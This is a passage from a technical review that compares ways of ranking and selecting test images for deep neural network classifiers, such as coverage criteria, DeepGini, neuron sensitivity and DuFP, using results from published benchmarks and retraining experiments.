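| Surprise, distance version | 92.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 57.9 |
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 70.9 | 68.9 |
| One minus highest probability | 98.2 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 68.8 |

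DeepGini scored far higher than the coverage criteria in every column, but about the same as one minus the highest probability. Its scores were lower on CIFAR-10 partly because the network was right only about 69% of the time, so even a perfect order would have scored about 85%. Neuron coverage did worse than chance on MNIST, which means the digits that activated the most neurons were less likely to be misclassified. Starting with the digits that activated the fewest neurons would have scored 61.4%.

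Newer results are similar. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 existing methods on four image and two text datasets, and found that coverage methods were the weakest group overall. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, neuron coverage with the total method scored 46.2%, while DeepGini scored 77.2%. Multisection coverage with the additional method took more than 100 hours for a VGG-16. Several recent methods that need much more computation than DeepGini were no more reliable than the simple output scores.

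These experiments provide little evidence about very deep convolutional networks. The deepest one that Feng's and Li's groups tested was a 20-layer ResNet. Li's group used a transformer for the larger photographs of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

### Neuron sensitivity

The clearest claim that internal neurons beat output probabilities comes from Huang, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Sensitivity Guided Test Case Selection for Deep Learning Testing*. Their method makes a slightly altered copy $x'$ of each image $x$, for example by rotating or blurring it, and adds up how much the activations change:

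$$\mathrm{score}(x)=\sum_{n\in S}\left|a_n(x)-a_n(x')\right|$$

Here $S$ contains the 10% of neurons that react most strongly to such changes. If one neuron goes from 0.4 to 0.3 and another from 0.5 to 0.3, the score is $0.1+0.2=0.3$. Images with high scores come first, on the assumption that a network is more likely to be wrong about an image if its neurons react strongly to small changes.

Huang and colleagues tested this on images they had shifted, rotated, blurred or altered in other ways. The table gives the percentage of misclassified images among the 5% that each method selected.

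| Network and dataset | Random | Neuron coverage | DeepGini | Neuron sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, MNIST | 21.3 | 22.6 | 61.8 | 81.8 |
| LeNet-5, SVHN | 28.8 | 29.1 | 53.2 | 52.7 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 30.9 | 28.4 | 60.2 | 68.6 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 28.8 | 28.2 | 50.4 | 71.4 |

Neuron sensitivity led by a wide margin on most networks and took only about ten seconds, but its advantage disappeared in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, its average percentage of faults detected (APFD) was 53.4%, against 77.2% for DeepGini. On corrupted images, its APFD was 53.5%, against 70.1% for DeepGini. These results may not conflict, because the two studies use different scores and a method can do well on the first 5% of images and badly on the rest. Still, random ordering gives an APFD of about 50%, so scores this close to it suggest that the ranking is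 not generally reliable.

A possible weakness of the score is its dependence on the size of the activations. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling every pixel value doubles every activation, and therefore the changes caused by a rotation and the score, without affecting the label. Real networks have biases, and many rescale their activations, but a bright image may still rank above a dark one for reasons unrelated to errors.

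### Detecting unfamiliar images

Internal activations have worked better on images unlike the training data. Part of the evidence is a result that Li and colleagues did not point out. With the total method, an image's multisection coverage falls below $1/k$ only when some neuron's activation is outside its training range, so the method ranks ordinary images first and the most extreme ones last, the opposite of what a tester looking for unusual images wants.

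Weiss and Tonella's results fit this explanation. On the mixed MNIST set, multisection coverage scored 29.8%, while strong activation coverage, which ranks images by how many neurons exceed their training maximum, scored 70.4%. The two scores add up to 100.2%, about what they would if one order were the reverse of the other.

Li and colleagues also ranked sets in which half the images were ordinary and half had been altered by an adversarial attack. The last row of this table is calculated from the row above it.

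| Method, APFD in % | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 51.6 | 49.6 | 50.3 |
| Best of all the methods compared | 66.8 | 56.4 | 69.4 |
| Multisection coverage, total method | 26.7 | 33.6 | 27.5 |
| The same order reversed | 73.3 | 66.4 | 72.5 |

The reversed order beats every published method on all three sets. If every attack on SVHN succeeded, about 52% of the images would be errors and the best possible score would be about 74%, so the reversed order is close to perfect. It probably separates attacked images from ordinary ones rather than errors from correct predictions, since most errors in these sets are attacked images. On ordinary images from the same datasets, multisection coverage scored between 49% and 51%, so neither order is useful there. Li and colleagues left boundary and strong activation coverage out of the benchmark, although these count out-of-range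 neurons directly. Both criteria need testing on new attacks before a developer relies on this result.

DeepGini's scores near 50% contrast with the 0.991 that Feng and colleagues measured on ordinary and adversarial digits together. The choice and strength of the attacks probably explain the difference. An attack that continues after the predicted label has changed can make the network confident in the wrong answer, so that its output probabilities no longer indicate an error.

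Li and colleagues proposed a method of their own, DuFP, that looks for uncertainty and unfamiliarity together. It uses the activation trace in the last hidden layer, scaled to length 1, and measures the distance $r_c$ from a new image to a nearby training image of each class $c$. (It uses the $k$-th nearest image rather than the nearest, so one odd training image matters less.) Let $\hat c$ be the predicted class, $c^*$ its strongest rival and $d$ the number of neurons in the layer. If the classes have equal numbers of training images,

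$$\text{ambiguity}=\left(\frac{r_{\hat c}}{r_{c^*}}\right)^{d},\qquad \text{atypicality}\propto r_{\hat c}^{\,d}$$

An image at a distance of 0.30 from its predicted class and 0.33 from the rival is ambiguous. One at distances of 0.90 and 1.30 is less ambiguous but more atypical. DuFP takes the logarithm of both measures, rescales them to between 0 and 1, and normally weights ambiguity at 0.8 and atypicality at 0.2.

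DuFP's gain over DeepGini was small on ordinary images, with 78.8% against 77.2% on CIFAR-10 and 87.4% against 86.9% on ImageNet-100, but much larger on the attacked SVHN set, with 65.8% against 50.3%. DuFP took 11 seconds on CIFAR-10 and about five minutes on ImageNet-100, much less time than labelling takes. Its designers ran the comparison, so the small gains in particular need independent confirmation.

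Surprise also looks worse in this benchmark than it probably is. Li and colleagues converted it to surprise coverage and ranked images by the buckets they filled. This ranking scored about 50% on most sets. Weiss and Tonella found that ranking images directly by surprise often works better, because it puts the most unfamiliar images first.

### Keeping the selection varied

The top-ranked images can include many errors of the same kind. To measure variety, Huang and colleagues grouped errors by true and predicted label, so "cat labelled as dog" is one type and "dog labelled as cat" is another. With ten classes, there are 90 possible types. The researchers measured how quickly each method found new types as it selected up to 20% of the images. A score of 100 would mean finding every type immediately.

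On CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, DeepGini scored 62.2, random selection 74.2, distance-based surprise 77.0 and neuron sensitivity 77.3. DeepGini selected far more errors than random selection, but they covered fewer types. On the same dataset with ResNet-20, DeepGini scored higher than random selection. Neuron coverage, which is meant to broaden testing, scored below random selection on all eight combinations of network and dataset. A method that finds more errors also has more chances to find new types, so comparing methods at an equal number of errors would be a better test of variety.

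Variety matters even more when the aim is to estimate a network's accuracy. DeepGini favors images the network is unsure about, so if the network misclassifies 60 of the 100 images ranked highest, that doesn't mean its overall error rate is 60%. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* instead selects images whose activations in the last hidden layer are distributed like those of the full collection. It reports that this method needs only about half as many labels as random sampling for an equally precise estimate. This is a strong use for internal activations because the small sample represents the full collection.

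### Extra data or better guidance?

Developers can also add the selected images to the training set and retrain the network. Accuracy may rise just because the network has more data, so the useful comparison is with retraining on the same number of randomly chosen additional images.

Feng and colleagues split a collection of adversarial examples in two, ranked one half using DeepGini or a coverage criterion, added the first 10% of that ranking to the training data, and tested the retrained network on the other half. On average over eight combinations of network and dataset, accuracy reached 96% with DeepGini and between 83% and 85% with the coverage criteria. The original networks had misclassified all of these images, so accuracy started at zero, and most of the rise came from training on adversarial examples rather than from how they were selected. The experiment did not include a random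 selection, so it isn't possible to tell whether coverage helped or did harm. The attacks also targeted the original network, so these figures don't show how accurate the retrained one would be under a new attack.

Weiss and Tonella included the random selection. The table shows accuracy on mixed sets of ordinary and corrupted images. The lower rows give the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from retraining on random images.

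| | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before retraining | 93.68% | 72.17% | 64.74% |
| Accuracy with random images | 95.52% | 75.20% | 65.66% |
| Neuron coverage, total method | −0.86 | −0.62 | −0.03 |
| Boundary coverage, total method | −1.05 | −0.93 | −0.15 |
| Boundary coverage, additional method | +0.26 | +0.71 | +0.09 |
| Surprise, distance version | +0.80 | +1.41 | +0.38 |
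| DeepGini | +0.89 | +1.30 | +0.57 |

On every dataset, the extra data contributed more to accuracy than any of these methods of choosing it. On Fashion-MNIST, adding random images raised accuracy by 3.03 points, and choosing them with DeepGini added another 1.30. Choosing images by total neuron coverage raised accuracy by 2.41 points, 0.62 less than random selection. Without the comparison with random selection, this method would have looked successful.

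The two rows for boundary coverage differ only in how the tester used the criterion. The additional method avoids images that repeat what earlier ones covered, and it produced a gain instead of a loss on all three datasets. This is modest evidence that coverage can help keep training data varied. Surprise was clearly worse than DeepGini at finding errors but did about as well in retraining, probably because retraining benefits from unfamiliar images even when the network already classifies them correctly.

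Larger claims for internal activations should also be checked against random selection. Kim and colleagues reported that retraining on images sampled by surprise improved accuracy against adversarial examples by up to 77.5%, but this was the best result among their experiments. Huang and colleagues did include random selection, and reported that selecting by neuron sensitivity usually improved accuracy by at least one percentage point more than the other methods.

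### Retraining on generated images

Pei and colleagues claimed that retraining on DeepXplore's images raised accuracy by up to 3%. They added 100 generated digits to the 60,000 in the MNIST training set and trained three LeNets for five more epochs. Accuracy was on average 1% to 3% higher than when they added the same number of adversarial or randomly selected images.

Using equal numbers of images controls for the amount of extra data but doesn't isolate the effect of coverage. DeepXplore also searches for disagreements between networks, and the comparison includes no images generated with the coverage term switched off. The 3% gain must also reflect a lower starting point or a different measure, because the LeNets already classified more than 98% of ordinary test digits correctly, which left less than two percentage points to gain.

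The 2020 study by Shenao Yan and colleagues found that adversarial training, in which the network trains on examples from a gradient attack, improved robustness more than retraining on images from a coverage-guided generator. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the replication by Yang and colleagues, confirmed this result. Adversarial training is therefore the better choice for a developer worried about gradient attacks.

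But adversarial training did not repair the errors that the coverage-driven method had found. This may have been because the generator used changes that a gradient attack cannot imitate. Yang and colleagues tested this explanation by limiting the generator to differentiable changes, for which a program can compute gradients, and the errors remained after adversarial training. The two methods therefore expose different weaknesses, and a network that resists tiny pixel changes may still fail on a rotated or blurred image.

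This is a good reason to train on a wider range of altered images, but not necessarily to choose them by coverage, because the same rotations and blurs applied at random might expose and repair the same errors. Researchers could check this by retraining copies of one network on equal numbers of images from the same generator, with coverage guidance for only half the copies, and then testing all of them on new alterations and new attacks.
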